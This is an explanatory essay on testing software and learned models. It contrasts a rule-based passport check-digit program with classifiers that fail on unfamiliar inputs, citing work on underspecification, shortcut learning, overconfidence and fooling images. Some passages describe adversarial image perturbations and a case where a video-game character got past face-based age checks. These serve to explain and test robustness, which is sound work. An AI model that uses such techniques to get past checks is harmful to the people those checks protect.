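# Why AI systems fail differently from conventional software, and how to test for unexpected behaviour

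## What does testing conventional software take for granted?

Software testers look for defects in a program and judge its quality, mostly by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones. They developed their methods for conventional software, in which a programmer writes explicit rules for each kind of input. For many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a developer instead collects examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program reproduces them. Nobody has decided what the program should do with inputs unlike those examples. Testers can still use the old methods, but they learn less from a passed test, because the methods rely on assumptions that conventional programs usually satisfy and these AI systems often do not.

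### A program that checks a passport's printed data

Border equipment reads two lines of text at the foot of a passport's photo page. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the format of this machine-readable zone. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) permits 37 characters in it: the capital letters A to Z, the ten digits, and "<", which fills empty positions. Each line of a passport's zone holds 44 characters, and the document's passport volume defines every position. The upper line begins with P. Positions 22 to 27 of the lower line hold the expiry date, with two digits each for year, month and day, and position 28 holds a check digit calculated from that date.

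The check digit lets a reading device notice that it has misread something. The device multiplies the digits by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adds the products, divides by 10 and keeps the remainder. For a six-digit date this gives

$$c = (7d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3 + 7d_4 + 3d_5 + d_6) \bmod 10$$

ICAO gives the example of 27 July 1952, which is written 520727 in the machine-readable zone. Multiplying the digits by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1 gives 35, 6, 0, 49, 6 and 7. These add up to 103, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 10, so the passport carries 5207273. The same rule works for passport numbers, with letters counted as 10 to 35 and the filler character as zero.

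If the device mistakes one digit of the date for another, the remainder always changes, because 7, 3 and 1 share no factor with 10. But the check can miss two neighbouring digits in the wrong order if they differ by five. For example, 520772 gives a sum of 113 and the same check digit, 3. A separate rule has to catch that error by rejecting 72 as a day in July.

A specification states what a system should do for each kind of input. For this checker, it could be to accept the two lines if they have the right length and characters, the dates exist, the check digits match and the passport has not expired, and to refuse everything else. ICAO's format supplies most of the detail. Whoever commissions the program has to decide the rest, including which century a two-digit year belongs to and whether a passport is still valid on its expiry date. We assume here that it is.

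### Choosing a few tests out of very many

Running a program on every possible input would show whether it is correct, but a single line of 44 characters, with 37 choices for each, can take about 10<sup>69</sup> forms, which is too many to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) made the same point with a much smaller set of inputs, the 2<sup>54</sup> pairs of 27-bit integers that a circuit might have to multiply. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years, and any sample small enough to run might miss whole classes of critical cases. This is the reasoning behind his often-repeated remark that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

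The remark is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on it, notes that when the number of possible inputs is finite, trying all of them does prove correctness. This isn't feasible for the whole checker, but it is for the check-digit rule alone. Six digits make a million strings, and in seconds a computer can compare the program's answer for each one with that of a second, separately written program.

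So testers choose, and mostly they choose by equivalence class: a set of inputs that the program should treat alike. Cerquozzi, Decoutere and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus*, the basic syllabus of an international certification scheme for testers, give the reasoning. If one member of a class exposes a defect, any other member should expose it too, so one test per class is enough. For the expiry date, with the program running on 5 December 2026 and the rest of the zone correct, the classes might look like this:

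| Class | Positions 22–28 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Real date, not yet past | 3106154 | accept |
| Real date, past | 2403100 | refuse |
| Date that does not exist (month 13) | 2713052 | refuse |
| Letter where a digit belongs | 3I06155 | refuse |
| Wrong check digit | 3106157 | refuse |

Each refused string breaks exactly one rule, and the check digits in the middle three rows are deliberately correct. If the string with month 13 also had a wrong check digit, a program that didn't check months would still refuse it, and the test would pass for the wrong reason.

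The table leaves out the edges between classes, where programmers most often make mistakes. Boundary values are the smallest and largest members of a class. *Boundary Value Analysis* (Roman, 2025) describes testing them as among the most widely used techniques, simple and very effective against one common type of defect. For the expiry date, the tester needs to try yesterday, today and tomorrow. Suppose the programmer meant to write "accept if the expiry date is today or later" but wrote "accept if the expiry date is today". The program correctly refuses yesterday's date and accepts today's, so only tomorrow's date reveals the mistake. Cerquozzi and colleagues use a similar mistake to explain why testing a boundary with both its neighbours is stricter than testing it with one. The technique requires classes whose members have an order, so it works for dates but not, for instance, for photographs.

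### What a passed test rests on

That one date can stand for thousands is an assumption about the program, and the computer scientist Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, gave it a name and an exact form. Her uniformity hypothesis for a class $D$, a program $P$ and a requirement $\Phi$ states that if $P$ meets the requirement for one member of the class, it meets it for all of them:

$$\forall t_0 \in D:\ \big(P \models \Phi(t_0)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall t \in D:\ P \models \Phi(t)\big)$$

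Gaudel advises testers never to present a set of tests without the hypotheses behind it. The more a tester assumes about the program, the fewer tests they need, down to none if they assume that it is correct.

The hypothesis can be false even for the passport checker. Suppose the programmer's table of month lengths gives February 28 days in every year. The program accepts 15 June 2031 and refuses 29 February 2028, though both are real dates in the future and belong to the same class. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. They observe that after a failure in use, one can always say the class was too broad. Here, a finer division would have put leap days in a class of their own, but the tester learns that this division was needed only once the fault is known.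 Hamlet and Taylor also show that if all members of each class had the same specified output and the same actual output, a successful set of tests would prove the program correct, so in general testers cannot expect to have such classes. They regard the method as essential for finding forgotten cases and for hunting rare, catastrophic failures, but they object to the confidence people draw from a few passed tests.

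People trust a table with five rows largely because a programmer can read the program's code. The same few lines handle 15 June 2031 and 16 June 2031, and the programmer can see that nothing in them distinguishes the two days. The uniformity hypothesis is a guess about behaviour, but here the code supports it independently of the tests. Dijkstra drew a similar lesson from his multiplier. He argued that a convincing case for correctness has to take the mechanism's structure into account, because someone who treats it as a sealed box can only sample its behaviour.

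Every row of the table also has an expected result, which is not always available for other programs. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is right: a rule, a reference answer, a person or another program. The oracle for the check digit is simple arithmetic. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) describes two common substitutes for programs without such a clear oracle. One looks only for crashes and hangs, so it misses a program that returns a wrong answer without either. The other records the program's current behaviour and reports any later change, so it treats existing faults as correct.

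When a test fails, the tester expects that someone can repair the program. Cerquozzi and colleagues divide this work into reproducing the failure, finding the defect and fixing it. In the checker with the faulty expiry rule, the test with tomorrow's date fails every time. The programmer traces the failure to the line with the wrong comparison and can fix it by changing only that line. The programmer then runs the failed test again and repeats the others in case the repair has broken something else.

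Much of the checker's safety comes from the final rule in its specification, which is to refuse everything else. If the program is given a photograph of a cat, the character reader finds no two lines of 44 characters, the input fails to parse, and the program refuses it. Nobody on the project needed to anticipate inputs like this. Cerquozzi and colleagues mention that teams disagree about what an "invalid" input is. Some mean an input that the program should reject, and others mean one for which the specification defines no processing. The disagreement hardly matters for this checker, because it is specified to refuse anything the other rules do not cover.

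This property comes from how somebody wrote the checker, and not all conventional software has it. Other programs can mishandle strange inputs, and some have faults that testing misses. The checker also examines only the characters in the machine-readable zone, so a forger who can calculate the check digits can print data that it will accept, even if the photo above is not of a person.

### Programs fitted to examples

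To judge the whole page, with its portrait, layout and print, a developer would need rules for how a genuine passport looks in a photograph under any lighting and at any angle, and nobody knows how to write those rules. The usual solution is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers to fit examples. The developer gathers, say, 10,000 photographs, labels each one "passport" or "not a passport", and uses most of them as training data. The model computes an answer for a photograph, and a training procedure measures how far that answer is from the label and shifts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. The procedure repeats these steps for all the training photographs, usually many times.

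The result is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It gives each photograph a score, for instance between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those it rates as more passport-like. A threshold turns the score into a decision. With the threshold at 0.5, a photograph that scores 0.62 passes; at 0.9 it fails. Raising the threshold can only shrink the set of accepted photographs, so fewer wrong documents get through and more genuine passports fail. A person can read and change the threshold, like a rule in conventional software, but the model computes the score from numbers, often millions of them, that a person can't read in that way.

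To measure how well training worked, the developer holds back some of the examples. If 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs form this held-out test set and the classifier gets 1,960 of them right, its held-out accuracy is 98%. The classifier was not trained on these photographs, so it must have done more than memorise. Its held-out accuracy estimates how often it will be right on further photographs, provided they come from the same source in the same mixture. The mixture matters because a program that accepts everything is 95% accurate when 95 in every 100 photographs show passports, and less accurate when fewer do.

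Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier as a test oracle. It reads a test and the code under test, then predicts whether the test should pass or fail. On held-out examples from the 17 software projects that supplied its training data, it was 97.65% accurate and caught about 96% of the failing cases. On 25 projects that were not in its training data, it caught 23% of the failing cases. Some of that drop may come from how the failing cases were made, because the researchers had to create them artificially and used a different method for the second set of projects. They also ran an earlier classifier on the same 25 projects, and it was 86.72% accurate but caught just under 3% of the failing cases. Only 9.1% of the cases in those projects were failures, so a program that always predicted "pass" would have been about 91% accurate.

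In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) proposes replacing the specification for learned systems with three things: a set of evaluation data, a list of measures such as accuracy or response time, and a limit for each measure. The system is acceptable if it stays within every limit. Alenezi also lists determinism, the same output for the same input, among the assumptions that learned systems break. That is true of models that pick their output partly at random, but a classifier whose internal numbers are fixed will normally give the same photograph the same score every time. The deeper difference is that the evaluation data give right answers only for the photographs they contain, whereas the passport checker's specification covers every possible string of characters, most of them by requiring the checker to refuse them.

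Fixing a mistake is also different. A wrong score comes from the combined effect of all the classifier's numbers rather than from a faulty line of code. The developer can add examples of the mistake and train again, but this may change any of the numbers, including those that produced correct answers elsewhere. The developer then has to rerun the old tests, with less assurance about which of them the change could affect. And if the collection contained no cats, the classifier wasn't trained on any, and the 98% result doesn't cover them. Given a cat, the classifier still computes a score, and it labels the cat a passport if the score clears the threshold.

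## Why would a passport checker accept something that is not a passport?

Suppose a developer wants to catch forged passports and trains a classifier on photographs of genuine and forged ones. It separates the two well on a held-out test set. Then someone holds a cat in front of the camera, and the classifier accepts it as a genuine passport. This can happen without a bug in the usual sense. Every training photograph showed a passport, genuine or forged, so training never corrected the classifier's score for a cat.

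A classifier trained to tell genuine passports from forged ones can do so by detecting signs of forgery, such as smudged print or a badly aligned portrait. A photograph of a cat has none of these signs, so the classifier can accept it even though a cat looks less like a passport than the crudest forgery does. The developer never trained the classifier to measure how much a photograph looks like a passport.

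### A video-game character passes two age checks

A case from July 2025 is similar in some ways. The United Kingdom had just begun enforcing rules that require certain websites to check users' ages, and some sites let users pass the check by showing their face to a camera. According to Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws*, an X user announced on 25 July that a video game's photo mode had got him past the check on Discord, a chat platform. Tom Warren, a journalist at The Verge, then pointed a phone at a monitor showing the game's main character and passed too. The trick also worked on Reddit but failed on Bluesky. Discord used a service called k-ID, Reddit used Persona and Bluesky used Yoti.

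The k-ID check also required users to open and close their mouths, to show that a living person was in front of the camera. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* describes how a staff member did this with the game's own controls, which let a player choose the character's expression. The whole process took about thirty seconds. The magazine thought the mouth test would probably stop a printed picture of a game character.

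Neither article explains what went wrong inside the two services. The character has the face of an adult actor, so a model that estimates age from faces may have given a sensible estimate. The checks missed that the face did not belong to a person in front of the camera, and the mouth test catches only some such cases. Yoti's refusal shows that a face check can stop this trick, although a few attempts by journalists can't show how often any of the three services would fail. This failure was easier to foresee than the cat failure, because a realistic game character closely resembles a real user and people had a reason to try it.

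### A model with only two answers

A more basic limitation is that the passport classifier can only choose from its fixed list of classes, which is called closed-set classification. With two classes, the scores for "genuine" and "forged" always add up to 1, which leaves no score for "neither". For example, a photograph that scores 0.982 for genuine scores 0.018 for forged.

A score near 0.5 means that the model rates the two classes as about equally likely, not that the image is neither. A genuine passport in poor light could easily get the same score. The classifier may also reject a cat for the wrong reason. If the cat scores 0.018, the classifier has labelled it a forged passport with 98.2% confidence. The gate stays shut, which matters most, but an officer who reads the result will look for a forger.

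The developer could add a third class called "something else", but they would have to collect examples of it, and the classifier would still have no training on anything they left out. An input unlike the training data is an unfamiliar input, which researchers call "out-of-distribution".

### What the training photographs leave undecided

A very small model shows how training can leave the answer for a cat open. Let $f_1$ be 1 if a photograph looks like a document and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f_2$ be 1 if the photograph shows signs of forgery and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes

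$$\text{score} = \sigma(b + w_1 f_1 - 8 f_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the constant $b$ and the weight $w_1$. The weight of $f_2$ stays fixed at −8 to keep the example small.

Every training photograph looks like a document, so $f_1 = 1$ for all of them. Genuine passports have $f_2 = 0$ and forged ones have $f_2 = 1$. Suppose training ends with $b + w_1 = 4$. A genuine passport then scores $\sigma(4) = 0.982$ and a forged one $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$. Any values of $b$ and $w_1$ that add up to 4 give these same scores. For a photograph of a cat, both features are 0, so the score is $\sigma(b)$.

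| $b$ | $w_1$ | Genuine passport | Forged passport | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.881 |
| −4 | 8 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The three versions agree on every photograph the developer has, so they have the same held-out accuracy, and another million photographs of passports would not distinguish them. Two of the three accept the cat at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the version with $b = 2$ reject the cat, but not the version with $b = 4$, which gives the cat exactly the same score as a genuine passport.

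When a photograph has neither feature, only the constant $b$ remains, so $b$ acts as the default. In the conventional checker, somebody wrote a default rule to refuse everything else. Here, a positive $b$ makes the checker accept everything else, although nobody chose that default.

The training procedure determines which values $b$ and $w_1$ take. In the usual method, gradient descent, each photograph shifts $b$ in proportion to the error in its score, and shifts $w_1$ by the same amount multiplied by $f_1$. Since $f_1$ is always 1, the difference between $b$ and $w_1$ never changes. If both start at 0, both end at 2, and the cat scores 0.881. If $b$ starts at −6 and $w_1$ at 6, they end at −4 and 8, and the cat scores 0.018. Many procedures also add a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Among all pairs that add up to 4, this penalty selects 2 and 2 if it covers both numbers. If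 it leaves out $b$, as it often does, it selects $b = 4$ and $w_1 = 0$. A developer could choose either version without considering how it affects the cat's score.

One photograph with $f_1 = 0$ and the label "refuse" would break the tie, because it would lower $b$ while leaving $w_1$ unchanged. But a real classifier computes many features of its own from the pixels, and the developer can't easily tell which of them never varied in training. A version that refuses cats can also still give high scores to objects that look more like passports. Suppose a library card has $f_1 = 0.7$, because it looks rather like a document, and shows no signs of forgery. Its score would be $\sigma(-4 + 5.6) = 0.832$.

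### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. One of the paper's examples resembles the sum $b + w_1$. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ describes how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. The early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ individually, so two models can fit the counts equally well and predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

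D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the effect in large image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

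The random seed explains only a small part of this failure. Pixelation lowered the models' scores by more than 50 points on average, and the differences between models were small by comparison. On another test, with familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. So most of the drop was common to all 50 models. But the researchers describe their method as conservative, because changing the seed explores only some of the models that would fit the data.

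They also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again with different random starting points. The versions performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A clinic using that camera would have received a better or worse version by chance, and could not have learned which from the standard test.

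### Rules that work only on similar data

When several rules fit the training data, training can produce one that nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out data from the same source but fails under different conditions. As a demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned the shapes' locations rather than their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Scores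 on test pictures that share these patterns can't show which rule a network uses.

The same thing has happened with medical images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

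In the toy model, training doesn't favour one version over another, but in other cases it can favour the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' own examinations, so a classifier that didn't use them would have scored worse on the held-out test. Picking the model with the best held-out accuracy therefore makes the problem worse.

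Geirhos, interviewed in Cyber Valley's *Sometimes too convenient*, called the standard tests "too weak" because they often use only data similar to the training data. Later work suggests this is still a problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from a large set of questions about chest X-rays and trained a small language model on the questions and answers alone. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading image-reading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had never received an image, so its score came entirely from patterns in the text.

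### Confidence far from the training data

The toy model becomes more confident as inputs become stranger. Take the version with $b = 4$ and $w_1 = 0$, and let $f_2$ take values other than 0 and 1. A photograph with $f_2 = -1$, perhaps of a blank sheet with no print to smudge, looks even less forged than a genuine passport does. Its score is $\sigma(4 + 8) = 0.999994$, well above the 0.982 of a genuine passport, and at $f_2 = -2$ the score is even closer to 1. The model has learned which direction leads away from forgeries, but it sets no limit on how far a photograph can go in that direction.

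Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this. A ReLU is a simple unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the network's output $f_k$ for class $k$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Starting from almost any input $x$ and multiplying it by a growing factor $\alpha$, one eventually enters a last region and stays in it. There, the output for one class pulls further and further ahead of the others. The confidence $p_k$ in that class depends only on the size of its leads:

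$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-(f_k - f_r)}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every lead $f_k - f_r$ grows without limit, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. The words "almost any" allow for exceptional directions, such as changing only $f_1$ in the toy model with $w_1 = 0$, which never changes the score. The theorem covers ReLU and closely related units, but many newer networks use other kinds. Most importantly for a passport checker, it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs.

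Where it does apply, raising the threshold can't solve the problem, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Hein and colleagues contrast this with an older design, the radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, it gives each of $K$ classes a confidence of about $1/K$. So a model can learn from examples without becoming highly confident far from them. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on images of noise, which lowered their confidence on some other unrelated images too. Developers can also add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but these detectors have limits too.

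In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their program altered images at random, kept the ones with the highest scores and repeated this over many generations. With a network trained on handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce meaningless static that the network labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. Static rarely worked on a network trained on ImageNet, where the median confidence was about 22%, although the program reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Images made of regular patterns reached a median of 88% on the same network. Many of them contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

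These networks are now very old, and the program searched for images that would fool them, so we can't tell from the results how confident a network would be about an ordinary photograph of something unfamiliar. The results do show that a network can be highly confident about images far from its training data, even when pixel values are limited. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier has to divide the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that contains training examples.

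They also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. This didn't help the digit network. Even after 15 rounds, the program always found new images that scored 99.99%. For the ImageNet network, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12% after one round. The researchers suspect that the patterned images were easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

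### Three things called a boundary

Software testers and people who study learned models both talk about boundaries, but the word can mean three different things. A tester who confuses these meanings may look for failures in the wrong place.

| Boundary | What fixes it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in a specification | A person's decision | The program applies the limit wrongly, for instance by refusing a passport on its last valid day |
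| Decision boundary | The training procedure | A slightly different input gets a different answer |
| Edge of the training data | What the developer collected | The model gives an answer that nobody chose, sometimes with high confidence |

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. A conventional program also has a boundary between accepting and refusing, which the programmer tries to put exactly on the limit in the specification. Boundary value analysis checks whether that boundary is in the right place. A classifier usually has no specified limit to check against, because no document states how much smudging a genuine passport may have.

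With $b = 4$ and $w_1 = 0$, the decision boundary of the toy model is the line $f_2 = 0.5$. The genuine passport and the cat both have $f_2 = 0$, so they are equally far from the boundary. A tester who tries better and better forgeries will find where the model switches but will never come across the cat, because the cat lies outside the range of the training photographs, which all have $f_1 = 1$.

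Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a different answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a change too small for people to see made a network label a lion as a "library". Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a passport checker multiplies each of a million pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, then adds the results and converts the total into a score. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Together, these changes raise the total by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. A forged passport that had a total of −4 and a score of 0.018 would now have a total of 6 and a score of 0.998. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about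 0.01, so a tester who adds random noise might conclude that the model is stable.

An altered forgery and a cat are therefore different problems. The forgery still looks like a passport, and someone has to calculate the alteration using the model itself or a similar one. A cat is nothing like the training data, and anybody can hold one up without knowing how the model works. Training on altered passports may help against altered forgeries, but in the toy model it would leave $b$ and $w_1$ as undecided as before, because altered passports still have $f_1 = 1$.

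Small alterations to an image can still fool recent systems. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models of this kind remain vulnerable to an attack targeting only the component that processes the image.

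### Do vision-language models share the weakness?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. If someone shows it a picture of a cat and asks whether the passport is genuine, it can reply that the picture shows a cat. It doesn't have to choose between two classes, which removes one cause of the passport failure. But it still needs to have learned when to reply this way.

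Asadi and colleagues tested this by asking questions about images and leaving the images out. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described, without any sign of doubt, details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that are common in benchmark tests, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included licence plates, diagnoses and expiry dates.

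Some models do this more than others. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three openly available models were asked 1,300 questions without the images and never refused to answer. A fourth, Gemma 4, refused some types of question far more often than others. It refused all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count things.

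*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that closely matches the toy model. Ordinary training data pair each question with the right image, so the training error doesn't depend on how a model would reply to a blank or unrelated one. The team gave ten openly available models questions with a blank image, a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray, and an image from a different field. Before any extra training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45% to 88% of cases. The team then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. In the table, the three middle columns give the share of invalid images that the model treated as valid, and the last column gives the share of valid images for which it wrongly declined to answer.

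| Examples in the extra training | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

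Extra training on valid images alone made the model much worse at noticing invalid ones. A general model adapted to passports using only genuine and forged examples could likewise lose some of its ability to notice that an image shows a cat instead of a passport, although that case was not tested. Adding blank images to the training solved the problem for blank images but did almost nothing for wrong images. Even after training on all four kinds of example, wrong images from the same field remained the hardest to notice, as the library card was for the toy model.

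The model did not need examples from every field, however. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of their ten fields out of the training, the model's error rate in that field averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% of a model trained on all ten. A developer may therefore need examples of each kind of mismatch, but not of every object. The training also makes the model decline more valid images. For the researchers' complete method, the figure ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs that differed only in the random seed. Larger models did better without any extra training. The version with 7 billion parameters treated 45% of invalid images as valid, compared with 28% for the version with 72 billion. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the AI model that judged the answers found more failures than human judges did.

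A developer can also bring back the old limitation by making the model choose from a list. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the model LLaVA failed to abstain on 99% of unanswerable questions about images when given answer options. The evidence on how well general models detect fakes in identity checks is mixed. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that general models without special training detected manipulated identity documents little better than chance. But *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025) found that vision-language models outperformed specialised detectors on unfamiliar kinds of fake images.

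Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, tested models on questions that they should correct, decline or answer only in part. When a question contained a false detail about the image, GPT-5 handled it properly 63% of the time, but only 14% of the time when the question also contained a part that the model could answer. Telling the models explicitly when to correct a question, express uncertainty or refuse made a large difference. Across all the simple questions, including unsafe and impossible requests, GPT-5 improved from 55% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49% to 85%. So a developer can write "refuse anything that is not a passport" into the instructions, much as a programmer writes a default rule, but the model may not follow it every time.

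## Is conventional software really more predictable than a learned model?

The passport checker with written rules is an unusually easy program to test. Most conventional software is much larger, and some of it fails in ways that surprise the people who wrote it. A fair comparison with learned models has to include those programs too.

### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Edward Adams analysed the design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to a summary by Ladkin (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years.

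Customers come across such faults because many copies of a program run at once. If 10,000 machines run continuously, a fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running will cause about two failures a year. A program can contain many of these faults and still work well. With 1,000 of them, each machine would fail about once every five years, and almost every failure would be new to the machine's owner.

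Testers have little chance of finding such faults first. Ladkin estimates that the best statistical testing finds faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, or about 11 years. A 5,000-year fault causes failures more than 400 times less often.

These figures are old and come from one company. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had usage data because it charged by machine use. Without such data, nobody can tell whether a fault is seldom reported because it is rare or because few people run the program.

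### Faults that vanish on a second attempt

Tandem Computers built machines with duplicate parts, so that one part could take over when another failed. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of these systems. Gray excluded the early troubles of new products and failures of unduplicated discs, which left 107 failures. Software caused about 25% of them, and administrative mistakes, such as those in maintenance and operation, caused 42%. Gray guessed that one fault per thousand lines survives testing, which would mean several thousand faults in Tandem's four million lines of code.

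Gray distinguished two types of fault to explain why so many faults caused so few failures. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes the same failure every time. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg, tends to disappear when someone looks for it, because it depends on temporary conditions such as the exact timing of two operations or a shortage of storage. Gray expected testing and months of use to remove most Bohrbugs and leave the Heisenbugs.

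He checked this with the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When one of its processes detected an error, it stopped and a partner process tried the same operation again. Of 132 software faults, only one made the partner fail too. Conditions had usually changed enough by then for the second attempt to succeed.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, questioned how far this applies. They counted how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier results for other software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, added network security products. The table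 shows the cumulative percentage of failures by number of conditions.

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, in use | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser, in development | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Web server, in development | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system, in development | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
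| Network security, in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 |

If testing and use left only obscure faults, failures in products in use should take more conditions to trigger than failures in products in development. The network security products fit that expectation, but the medical devices don't. The medical figures are incomplete, though, because only 109 of 342 recall reports contained enough detail to count the conditions, and a fault that nobody could reproduce would probably be among the missing ones. The counts also capture little about the timing and order of events, on which many Heisenbugs depend. So Gray may be right about the failures he counted, and Kuhn and colleagues may be right about theirs.

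These low counts make testing more practical. A device with 20 settings and ten values for each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four settings. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends covering combinations of four to six values. It calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

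The structure of ordinary code helps explain why this works. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 conditions that decide which part of the code runs next in software from five aircraft systems. About 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A model that reads photographs has no such structure. In the earlier example of an altered forgery, more than 400,000 pixels had to change by 0.01 before it passed, so tests that changed four or six pixels at a time would never have found the problem.

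### How Ariane 5 was lost

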